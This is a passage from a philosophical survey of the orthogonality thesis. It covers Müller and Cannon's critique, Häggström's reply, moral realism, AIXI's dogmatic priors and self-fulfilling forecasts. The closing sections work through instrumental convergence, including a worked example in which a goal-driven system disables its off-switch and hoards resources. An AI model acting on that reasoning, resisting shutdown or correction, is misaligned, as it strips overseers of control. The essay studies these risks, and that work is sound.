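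Bostrom's own condition is easier to meet. It requires motivations to be integrated with an agent's decision-processes, not with its beliefs, and the composite can't decide anything without its objective. A goal can be an agent's own even if it is easy to replace. A drug can quickly give a person a new craving, for example, and the craving is still hers. Ordinary opinion may be divided on this, though, since people sometimes say that an addict's craving "isn't really him".

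### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon's main argument is about whether a mind can reflect on its goals. They examine the usual case for thinking that AI might cause human extinction, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

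They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind humans have. They quote Bostrom's later definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal and does not reflect on it. Treating instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence doesn't fix the argument, because Premise 2 would then be true only of that part, while a machine that escaped human control would need all of general intelligence.

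Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. A person raised to care only about counting sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain should be able to do so too. A defender of premise 2 would have to say that the machine can't reflect on its goals, can but wouldn't, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly.

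If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, premise 1 becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they are not dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. In a scenario by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it infers that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. In their comparison, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess computer that considers its electricity supply is already thinking rather like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop widening the frame before it considered whether chess is worth the effort.

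They illustrate the point with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. In the usual story, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They write that the line between what it can and can't work out "seems to be arbitrary."

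The composite suggests a less arbitrary line, between forecasts of what actions would lead to and judgments about what matters. If its objective counts wins at Go, it will resist being turned off because the predictor forecasts fewer wins afterwards. The calculation only scores forecasts, so the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go never enters it. This line falls in a slightly different place from the one in the usual story. Müller and Cannon's list of inaccessible thoughts includes the thought that stabbing the human hurts them and is therefore something to avoid. In the composite, the predictor would forecast that stabbing hurts, but the objective would give that no score.

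One could reply on their behalf that the composite divides so neatly only because someone else wrote its list of actions. A system that had to find its own plans in an open-ended world would need to judge what was relevant, as the general does. If that judgment can't be separated from judging what is worthwhile, their question about where the machine would stop is a good one. But they don't show that the two judgments are inseparable, and much of what is relevant to winning a war has nothing to do with whether the war is worth winning.

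*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts that such systems lack something but calls it wisdom. It says that a system that optimizes a goal without checking whether the goal is worth optimizing lacks wisdom, but that its intelligence is unimpaired. If intelligence implied wisdom, it says, the orthogonality thesis would be false. Müller and Cannon could reply that people use their intelligence to ask this sort of question. The disagreement is partly about what counts as intelligence. It would be about more than wording if lacking wisdom made a system worse at achieving its goal, the kind of disadvantage Yudkowsky asks his opponents to find.

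### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he works through the four things a defender might say. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that humans can. He also rules out the possibility that it would revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goals. It would think about instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent, and human experience suggests that it is sometimes useful to consider one's ambitions as a whole.

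His main claim is that reflection would rarely lead to a change of goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" at this point is the number of paperclips, so it chooses the goal that would lead to more of them, which is nearly always the one it already has. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

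The composite also behaves this way. In the earlier example, building has an expected yield of 80 paperclips and planting yields only trees. Suppose that before acting, the paperclip composite can replace its objective with the one that counts trees. The predictor predicts that the composite will build if it keeps its objective and plant if it replaces it. Keeping the objective scores 80 and replacing it scores 0, so the composite keeps it. If a reliable outsider offered 100 paperclips for the replacement, replacing the objective would score 100 and the composite would do it.

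In Häggström's more dramatic version of that last case, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across if the maximizer refuses, and promises to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory partly meant to make agents immune to blackmail. Bostrom describes a friendlier case in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

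Häggström thinks that Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts relies on an ambiguity. A thought could be "accessible" in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the sense that the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can. Whether it reaches the conclusion depends on whether the thought is true, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Take the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, the killing has zero utility, so the machine correctly rejects the thought. Häggström can't think of any intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental.

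This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, provided that "better" and "negative utility" always mean better or worse by the agent's own goal. Müller and Cannon presumably meant something else when they wrote that some goals are better than others, and Häggström recognizes this. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On that reasoning, no amount of reflection could count as changing a final goal. Häggström concedes more than he needed to when he admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that such a machine can have stable final goals. The composite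 can avoid this circularity because its objective is a written rule that stays the same whatever the predictor learns. But the critic's original complaint was that the goal had only been moved into a rule outside the predictor.

Humans seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, so Häggström has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that people are confused about what they want and try out different aims until one feels right. He says the closest a human comes to a paperclip maximizer's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother. But confusion may not explain most changes of goal. A man who gives up a feud because he has come to see it as petty doesn't seem more confused than he was before.

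### The moral realist's case

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, sets out the realist's argument in six steps:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Intelligence tends to cause an agent to have true beliefs.
3. It therefore tends to cause an agent to have true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and motive, not to do it.
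5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

The argument has some force. A realist sees no reason for a superintelligence's knowledge to stop at physics and mathematics, and may add that people overcome strong instincts by thinking about them. The post argues against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. It acknowledges that the argument doesn't work against Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, which requires only one possible agent for each goal. One commenter objected that steps 2 to 4 describe tendencies of unknown strength, which together don't justify "likely".

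The fourth step is a version of moral internalism, the view that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. The post gives two reasons for it. The stronger is that for an ideally rational agent, judging something wrong provides a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. The weaker is that for a sufficiently rational agent, the judgment provides some motivation, which other motives could outweigh.

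Bostrom's answer works well against the weaker reason. He says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right about motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. A superintelligence might see that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and therefore be somewhat reluctant to do it, but still want paperclips far more. The realist can insist that the reason is decisive for an ideally rational agent, so no desire could outweigh it. Bostrom would then answer, as he does about the man who ignores future Tuesdays, that a brilliant planner needn't be rational in this demanding sense.

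Bostrom's agent with an overriding desire also helps answer the complaint that the goal is outside the mind, because the agent is a single mind that has the moral belief, is motivated by it, and acts against it. If such a mind is possible, the orthogonality thesis doesn't need the composite of predictor and goal. But Bostrom says only that assuming such an agent would be enough, and a realist who thinks understanding removes bad desires won't accept that assumption.

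Häggström points out that the realist needs objective moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and that knowledge to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and accepts that it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. Armstrong suggested to him that an AI's final goal could be pictured as moving through a space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goal could settle almost anywhere in that space, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle in only one place. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, which would leave designers some freedom but less than the thesis implies.

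### An oracle that knows and is unmoved

The wrapper would not use an oracle's moral knowledge even if the oracle could explain, better than any philosopher, why it is wrong to turn people into paperclips. This might seem to refute internalism, since the oracle has the knowledge and it has no effect.

Internalism probably wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) argues that people who expect it to do so misunderstand what it implies. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who can say what is right, and may even write excellent ethics papers, but don't care. Strong internalists rarely deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist who calls something wrong isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, perhaps because she only means that other people call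 it wrong. They can say the same about the oracle, but Dung notes that a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone is not comforting.

An internalist can keep her theory by saying that the oracle doesn't really understand morality, even though it predicts everything that people will say and think about it. But this supposed lack of understanding makes no difference to the oracle's answers, so her theory no longer protects anyone. Yudkowsky notes that the orthogonality thesis conflicts only with a very strong internalism, the view that what is right must motivate every being that understands it. He says that most philosophers who use the term now mean something weaker, roughly that a person who calls an act right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates her. That weaker view has no consequences for a machine that doesn't care what is right.

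The survey figures Dung gives don't suggest much confidence in the realist's combination of moral realism and internalism either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, so no more than about two in five can hold both. Dung thinks that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to reject internalism, which would make the true share smaller.

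The critic's better response is that the oracle has no final goals, so it is as unmoved by paperclips as by justice. An ethics textbook is unmoved too, and nobody takes this as evidence about how a mind with desires would respond to moral truth. Müller and Cannon raise a similar doubt when they ask whether a superintelligent AI with no motivation is possible, and whether it would be a danger. Showing that a mind can grasp the moral truth and not care about it requires a mind that cares about something. Human amoralists would be better evidence than any oracle, and Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

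But psychopaths may also be evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes their cognitive deficits as a sign that moral and non-moral abilities develop together. Railton hypothesises that a system might not learn to respond well to evidence without also learning to respond to what matters morally, and that removing one ability could seriously impair the other. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to be moral. He thinks that anyone who wants to undermine the thesis must show that a system needs certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. If learning to predict the world well did require such goals, the oracle would not be indifferent, and its answers might favour some objectives over others before anyone attached a wrapper.

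## The view that no real predictor is neutral between goals

In the example of paperclips and trees, the predictor's table of forecasts stayed the same whichever objective was installed only because the example stipulated that it would. A real predictor has limited memory and time, starts from some assumptions about the world, and learns from particular data. Critics have argued that goals can get into the predictor through each of these. If they are right, the construction may fail, though the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

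### Planning on a budget

In the 2012 exchange with Armstrong, Yudkowsky said that only something mysterious could stop people from building a general planner and giving it any criterion they liked. Wei Dai replied that this could happen without anything mysterious, because the only practical routes to superintelligence might be to evolve one or to upload the smartest humans and let them modify themselves, and these routes might severely limit its goals. General planners might meanwhile be unable to compete with humans until a superintelligence already existed. Another commenter suggested that almost all minds with the wrong morals might crash or fail to improve themselves.

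A third commenter objected that the recipe itself, trying out actions in simulation and picking the best, achieves very little per computation. Even with 10⁴⁰ flops, a computing speed the commenter thought could probably support a superintelligent mind, such a system would be "dumber than a housecat on many tasks". Good planners often work backwards from the result they want. For example, a gunner can solve an equation for the angle that hits the target instead of simulating a shot at every possible angle. This can take far less computation, but it works only for some goals, so a planner with limited computing power would be much better at some goals than others.

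This is true, but the thesis already allows for it. If nobody can work backwards from a result, an agent paid to produce that result, like the one in Yudkowsky's example, can't either. The difficulty comes from the goal itself, so it gives no reason to think that wanting the result makes an agent less intelligent.

Wei Dai's scenario is harder to answer, because it concerns which minds anyone could build. He suspected that defenders of the thesis meant only that the other minds were theoretically possible. If so, he asked who they were arguing against, and whether any AI researcher believed that a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power could not give AIs diverse goals. Some philosophers may believe something close to this, as the moral realist's argument shows, but his question is a fair one for anyone who wants to use the thesis to support a forecast.

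### What a limited predictor leaves out

A goal can also affect what a predictor knows. Suppose a composite gives a probability of 0.5 that its paperclip machine works and 0.5 that the soil outside is fertile. A working machine would make 100 paperclips, and fertile soil would grow 50 trees. Waiting still yields 10 paperclips and 10 trees for certain. The composite has time for one test before it acts.

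| Objective | Expected score with no test | After testing the machine | After testing the soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most paperclips | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Most trees | 25 | 25 | 30 |

With the paperclip objective, testing the machine is worth 5 paperclips, because the composite can wait if the machine is broken. Testing the soil is worth nothing. With the tree objective, only the soil test is worth anything. The two composites therefore start with the same predictor but gather different information. None of it is false, but if their objectives were then swapped, each would lack the information relevant to its new objective.

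*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog post, argues that machine-learning systems already specialise in this way because it saves computation. A fully separated design like the composite has to plan from scratch at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Many systems instead do the heavy computation once, during training, and store the results as a policy, a rule that maps situations directly to actions. A policy trained for one reward may be useless for another. If the reward also shapes what the system learns about the world, the system never learns facts that don't affect that reward, so nobody can recover them from it later.

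The essay's reposted version distinguishes two meanings of "orthogonality". Orthogonality in design means that someone can build an advanced AI for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime means that one AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. According to the reposted version, *Orthogonality is expensive* is only about runtime, but the orthogonality thesis needs only orthogonality in design. A system that has specialised in paperclips since its first day of training is a good example of an agent with that goal, even if it knows nothing about trees. Because the composite has orthogonality at runtime, the essay's argument makes it a poor guide to how efficient systems work but casts little doubt on the thesis.

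*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the stronger claim that intelligence can't work at all without values to determine what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences to consider. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A system that built a complete, value-neutral model of its situation and only then evaluated every option would never finish. Living things avoid this problem because their values work as "relevance filters". Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. The paper concludes that a machine devoted to maximizing paperclips would face an impossible task, because it would have to list every possible obstacle, from hurricanes to nesting birds, and then allow for interactions between its remedies, such as metal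 parts that keep out termites but rust.

The numbers show that a planner needs shortcuts, but not that those shortcuts have to come from a broad set of human or animal values. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and the judgments they use to ignore bad moves all serve the single aim of winning. A paperclip-maker could similarly ignore whatever was unlikely to affect the supply of paperclips, though it would miss some obstacles, as people do. If values have to act as relevance filters, its filter would be tuned to paperclips. That is a reason to doubt that its predictor is goal-neutral, but hardly a reason to doubt that such a machine could exist.

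The predictors for different goals might not differ much anyway. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second thesis, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. If so, they also need much of the same knowledge. Filling a continent with trees and filling it with paperclips both require physics, engineering, finance and a good understanding of the people who might object. A paperclip-maker would know more metallurgy, and a system that searched for prime numbers would know more number theory, but this specialized knowledge might be small compared with what they share. This is most plausible for ambitious goals, since an agent that wanted only to count the sand on Boracay could manage with much less knowledge.

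If a defender of the orthogonality thesis answers every practical objection by saying that some suitable agent is possible for each goal, they have not shown that the AIs people build will have unrelated goals and abilities.

### Values that shift as intelligence grows

A rival position, the obliqueness thesis, holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring every agent to the same ones. On this view, advanced agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. The argument is based on the limits on real agents and is directed against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though it also raises some doubt about the weak form.

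One argument for this view is that very intelligent agents would tend to get rid of inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink she started with and less money. Less intelligent agents often can't remove such inconsistencies, because working out exactly what consistent preferences require is infeasible in a complicated world. Intelligence and preferences are therefore not wholly independent. But wanting as many paperclips as possible is a consistent preference, and so is wanting as few as possible, so the pressure towards consistency would not remove either of these strange preferences. This is also why, according to the obliqueness thesis, not every agent ends up with the same values.

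Logical induction offers a mathematical model of the same idea. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, using something like a market in which a growing number of programs place bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so their probabilities resemble goals in that they can settle at almost any value. But they also change over time to fit the other probabilities, as beliefs do. If an agent represented its goal by statements of this kind, the goal could change as the agent reasoned. A designer could avoid this by writing the objective as ordinary code outside the reasoner, as the wrapper does, though critics of the construction find this separation artificial.

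Another problem arises for the composite when its predictor improves enough to describe the world in new terms. The objective gives points for paperclips, so it needs forecasts that mention paperclips. A better predictor might forecast the states of quantum fields without labelling anything a paperclip. Someone would then have to translate those forecasts into statements about paperclips, and different translations would give different scores in borderline cases. Improving the predictor could therefore change what the composite pursues, even if the objective stayed the same.

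One possible reply is that what people would call a paperclip is a fact, and a better predictor should be better at forecasting it. The objective could then give points for whatever people would call a paperclip. That works for objects on a desk, but people have no settled opinion about paperclip-shaped currents inside a star. The choice of how to count such cases probably doesn't matter much if the goal is paperclips, but it might matter a great deal for a goal such as happiness.

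The obliqueness thesis is hard to test because it gives no measure of how much values depend on intelligence. Its proponent guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees from pointing the same way, but admits it is unclear what question this guess answers.

### A prior that experience can't correct

Unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee neutrality either, because a predictor has to start with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. AIXI's prior favours short programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians represent the choice of language as a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For prediction alone, this choice matters little, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and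 Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

They take any policy that a computer could follow, called π, which might be as silly as always pulling the left lever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ξ be the ordinary average of all the hypotheses, weighted by an ordinary prior. They then construct a special hypothesis, ν, in two parts:

1. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives exactly the same forecasts as ξ.
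2. If the agent ever departs from π, ν forecasts a reward of 0 forever after, which they call "hell".

The new prior mixes the two, with a small number ε controlling how much weight ξ keeps:

`ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ`

Every hypothesis in the original prior still has some weight, so ξ′ is also a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are `1/(1+ε)` for ν and `ε/(1+ε)` for ξ. They never change while the agent follows π, because both hypotheses predict everything it sees equally well. The agent could learn that there is no hell only by departing from π, which it expects to be disastrous under this prior.

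Suppose ε is 0.01 and π is to keep pulling the left lever. According to ξ, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.02 and the right lever 0.9. Since ν and ξ agree about the left lever, its expected reward stays at 0.02. The right lever's falls to about 0.009, because ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes 0.9 × 0.0099. AIXI therefore pulls left, and keeps doing so as long as the left lever's expected reward is above 0.01. If it fell to 0.005, AIXI would try the right lever.

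This comes close to making the objective irrelevant. A designer could connect AIXI's reward to a counter of paperclips or of trees, and in both cases AIXI would pull the left lever, as long as it expected that to earn slightly more than the minimum. Leike and Hutter describe a task with a reward of 1 for each bit AIXI predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI scores one third, which is worse than guessing at random. With another prior, the intelligence measure that ranks AIXI highest gives doing nothing a nearly maximal score. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", which makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime.

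*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to more kinds of agents. It gives every hypothesis a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and it puts much more weight on the twins. A decade after Leike and Hutter's paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its notable example of a prior that stops AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

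Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural. *From AGI to ASI* argues that AIXI's usual prior isn't arbitrary, because it follows from first principles about simplicity. But those principles don't determine which machine to use when measuring simplicity, and Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to find a natural machine failed. Requiring that two machines can run each other's programs with only a short addition doesn't rule out dogmatic ones. When ε is 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the addition is about as long as a description of the ordinary machine, π and ε, and π can be a very short policy, such as "do nothing".

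AIXI still seeks reward, and it pulls the left lever because it has a false belief about what would happen otherwise. The result therefore doesn't show that a prior gives AIXI a new final goal. AIXI has become worse at pursuing the same goal, like the composite that waited because it underestimated its chance of building. For each objective, there could also be an agent with a better prior, which is all the weak form of the thesis requires.

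It can be hard to tell a false belief from an unusual goal, because a change in utilities can exactly offset a change in probabilities when calculating expected utility. Suppose rainy and dry scenarios each have a probability of 0.5. Changing these to 2/3 and 1/3, and halving the utility of every outcome in the rainy scenarios, multiplies every action's expected utility by 2/3, so the choice stays the same. An observer could therefore describe the dogmatic AIXI as intelligent and well informed, with pulling the left lever as its goal. The observer can test this description by reducing the left lever's reward to almost nothing. AIXI then stops choosing the lever, which suggests that the lever was only a means to reward.

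Not every agent is vulnerable. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts bits correctly, because a threat of endless punishment can't deter it. Some agents in worlds where no mistake is permanent also learn to act optimally. For other cases, Leike and Hutter recommend making the agent explore by trying actions that it doesn't currently expect to be best. They discuss one such agent, BayesExp, which eventually performs about as well on average as its situation allows, whatever machine defines its prior. However, it has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by entering a trap where no action makes much difference.

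The danger is greatest for the questions that a wrapper relies on. A wrapper has to compare the results of many actions but will carry out only one, and AIXI learns to forecast the results of actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. A predictor trained on a wide record of what other people and machines had done might be less vulnerable to this problem, since one of them may already have tried the relevant action.

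Even a good prior can leave the designer with a choice that isn't about facts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adapt AIXI to pursue a wider class of objectives. Some of its hypotheses forecast events only up to a certain point. Researchers sometimes read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to read it as complete ignorance about what comes next. Given the same forecasts, an agent that gives death a score of zero could act differently from one that assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know. The designer has to choose between the two readings because the forecasts don't determine which is right.

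### Learning from human writing

Language models learn to predict text written by people, whose values influence what they write. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives this as its main reason for saying that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models. Given the opening words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people continue. If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will consider machinery and materials. The paper puts the chance that it suggests feeding people into the machine at zero, except perhaps for what it has picked up from discussions of Bostrom's example.

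A model that predicts human writing also has to predict war plans, crime novels and the speeches of villains. Its output depends heavily on the preceding text, so a wrapper could word its queries to get the less pleasant continuations. But the model might still be biased in a way that affects the composite. Suppose the wrapper's query is what would happen if the factory used the townspeople as raw material. The wrapper needs a number of paperclips, but a model that predicts what people would write might produce a condemnation. Its answers would then be more useful for goals that people approve of than for goals that horrify them.

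The bias might affect what the model can do as well as how it behaves. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that models trained on large bodies of text are good at pursuing any goal that a human might plausibly have. Those goals include many terrible ones, but they may not include every goal the thesis covers. People have also written a great deal about wanting to survive and gain influence, and a system that learned to imitate such writing might come to act on those drives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* questions this, on the grounds that language models have no body to maintain and nothing to lose. But a model that lacks the biological drive might still imitate it, and finding out whether this happens requires measurements on actual models.

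The paper also argues that forcing a language model to maximize one quantity would make it less creative, and so worse at maximizing even that quantity. If this were true of every possible design, it would count against the strong form of the thesis, because pursuing a goal single-mindedly would make an agent worse at achieving it. The argument depends on the assumption that a maximizer would refuse to consider anything without an obvious connection to its goal. But a good maximizer would know that exploring such things often helps it achieve its goal, and would spend some of its time doing so for that reason.

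### Predictors and surprise

Predictive processing is a theory of the brain that says neurons constantly predict their inputs and adjust themselves to reduce their errors. Some people have argued that, if this is right, a predictor already has a goal. If someone connects its outputs to muscles, they say, it will learn to move in ways that make its inputs less surprising. In their view, it therefore values low surprise and can't have any final goal that conflicts with this. Humans seek out novelty, but they think this is because a separate system rewards humans with dopamine.

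The reply is that this argument confuses the rule that trains a system with what the system aims at. When a language model predicts a word badly, training adjusts it so that it would have predicted that word better. Training doesn't reward it for arranging to receive easier text later. Similarly, a student whose teacher corrects her arithmetic gets better at arithmetic, but needn't come to want easy sums. An advocate of the argument accepted that training makes only local corrections, and that a network trained this way wouldn't plan to avoid surprise unless it happened to develop the ability to plan.

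The advocate fell back on the narrower claim that nobody can train a network to maximize its own training error. This may be true, but it is equally true of networks at every level of intelligence, so it doesn't connect goals with intelligence. Such a goal also resembles the self-referring goals that Armstrong had already excluded from his version of the thesis.

The reply is weaker when a predictor's answers affect what it later has to predict. Suppose a trusted predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 0.99, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. If it publishes 0.1, most customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error, a common measure of how far forecasts miss, is about 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second. If training scores published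 forecasts against what happens afterwards, it will push the predictor towards publishing 0.99, which makes the bank likely to fail, although nobody gave the predictor that goal.

Something similar could happen inside the composite. Building paperclips succeeds with probability 0.8, so an accurate forecast leads the wrapper to build and has an expected squared error of 0.16. If the predictor instead forecasts that building will fail, the wrapper waits. Waiting has a certain result, so the predictor makes no error on the action taken, and nobody checks its forecast about building. Training that scores only forecasts about the actions taken would reward the false forecast, and the composite would avoid actions with uncertain results, whether its makers wanted paperclips or something else. Its makers could prevent this by sometimes carrying out an action at random and scoring that forecast too,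 but this is exploration again, with the same risks. They could also try to keep the effects of the predictor's answers out of its training altogether, as Bengio and colleagues propose.

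## The view that the risk argument needs only the composite

A composite with a slightly biased predictor, or one that nobody would call a mind, could still do a great deal of damage. The orthogonality thesis gets much of its attention because it is part of an argument that powerful AI could be catastrophically dangerous. If that argument requires only a machine that forecasts well and acts on a score, there is reason to worry even if the disputes about minds and neutral predictors remain unsettled. Bostrom makes a similar point when he explains why he defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. He wants to work out what different systems would do, and a system could fail every test of rationality or morality and still be very powerful.

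### The argument without minds

The argument can do without the word "mind":

1. A system can forecast the effects of its possible actions, over a wide range of subjects, better than people can.
2. It carries out whichever action has the highest expected score under some rule.
3. For many rules, the highest-scoring actions include gaining resources and preventing people from shutting the system down.
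4. Someone will build such a system with one of those rules, and the system will have enough freedom to take those actions.

If all four are true, a system will at some point compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to stop it. Whether it wins depends on how much better it is at forecasting.

The third premise is a version of Bostrom's second thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with different final goals would share some intermediate goals. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

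Suppose the composite can make 10 paperclips or plant 5 trees on each day it works, and its makers plan to run it for ten days. With probability 0.5, they will change their minds and switch it off after the second day. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets two days of work for certain and eight more with probability 0.5, which is six days on average. It could instead spend the first day disabling the switch and then work for nine.

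| Objective | Leave the switch | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| Most paperclips | 60 | 90 |
| Most trees | 30 | 45 |
| Most paperclips on the first day | 10 | 0 |

The first two composites disable the switch, although neither objective mentions it. With these numbers, disabling it is worthwhile whenever the chance of being switched off is above one in eight. The third composite leaves the switch alone because its objective gives no value to later days. Bostrom likewise limits his argument about survival to agents whose goals extend some way into the future.

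His argument about resources is similar. With advanced enough technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, and once it could launch a self-copying probe, it could collect more with very little further effort. Even an agent that cared only about one planet might collect resources elsewhere to build defences for that planet and computers to plan its use. A modest goal might not prevent this either. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as no other action scored higher.

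Bostrom qualifies this in several ways. An agent may find resources not worth the effort if they are hard to acquire, and it may have nowhere to expand if its rivals already hold them. Sometimes helping people would be the best way to get resources. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because an agent whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

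### Looking for a mind in the premises

The predictor in the switch example has to forecast what happens to paperclip production when the power goes off. This doesn't require self-awareness, because the forecast is about a machine, and the predictor could make the same kind of forecast about a lawnmower. But its model of the world does have to include the computer it runs on. A composite based on AIXI, which treats itself as separate from the world, might not predict that losing its hardware would reduce paperclip production.

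The second premise assumes some continuity. Disabling the switch is worth 90 paperclips only if the composite keeps the paperclip objective for the following nine days. If its makers installed a new objective every morning, staying switched on would produce no extra paperclips. The composite might then try to stop them from changing the objective, but it would need the ability to do so. So the argument requires one objective to govern many actions over time, but it doesn't require a single self. Bostrom notes that software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, until a population of them was more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. He suggests that it might then be better to distinguish agents by the goals they carry forward than by their bodies or personalities.

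The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called the convergent aims "basic drives", a term that does sound psychological. Bostrom dislikes it because it suggests an inner tug that an agent might resist by willpower. He says people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Similarly, the composite disables the switch because 90 is a higher score than 60. Müller and Cannon would ask why a system with such wide-ranging forecasts never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making. The restated argument can allow the system to evaluate this, provided the answer doesn't change the score.

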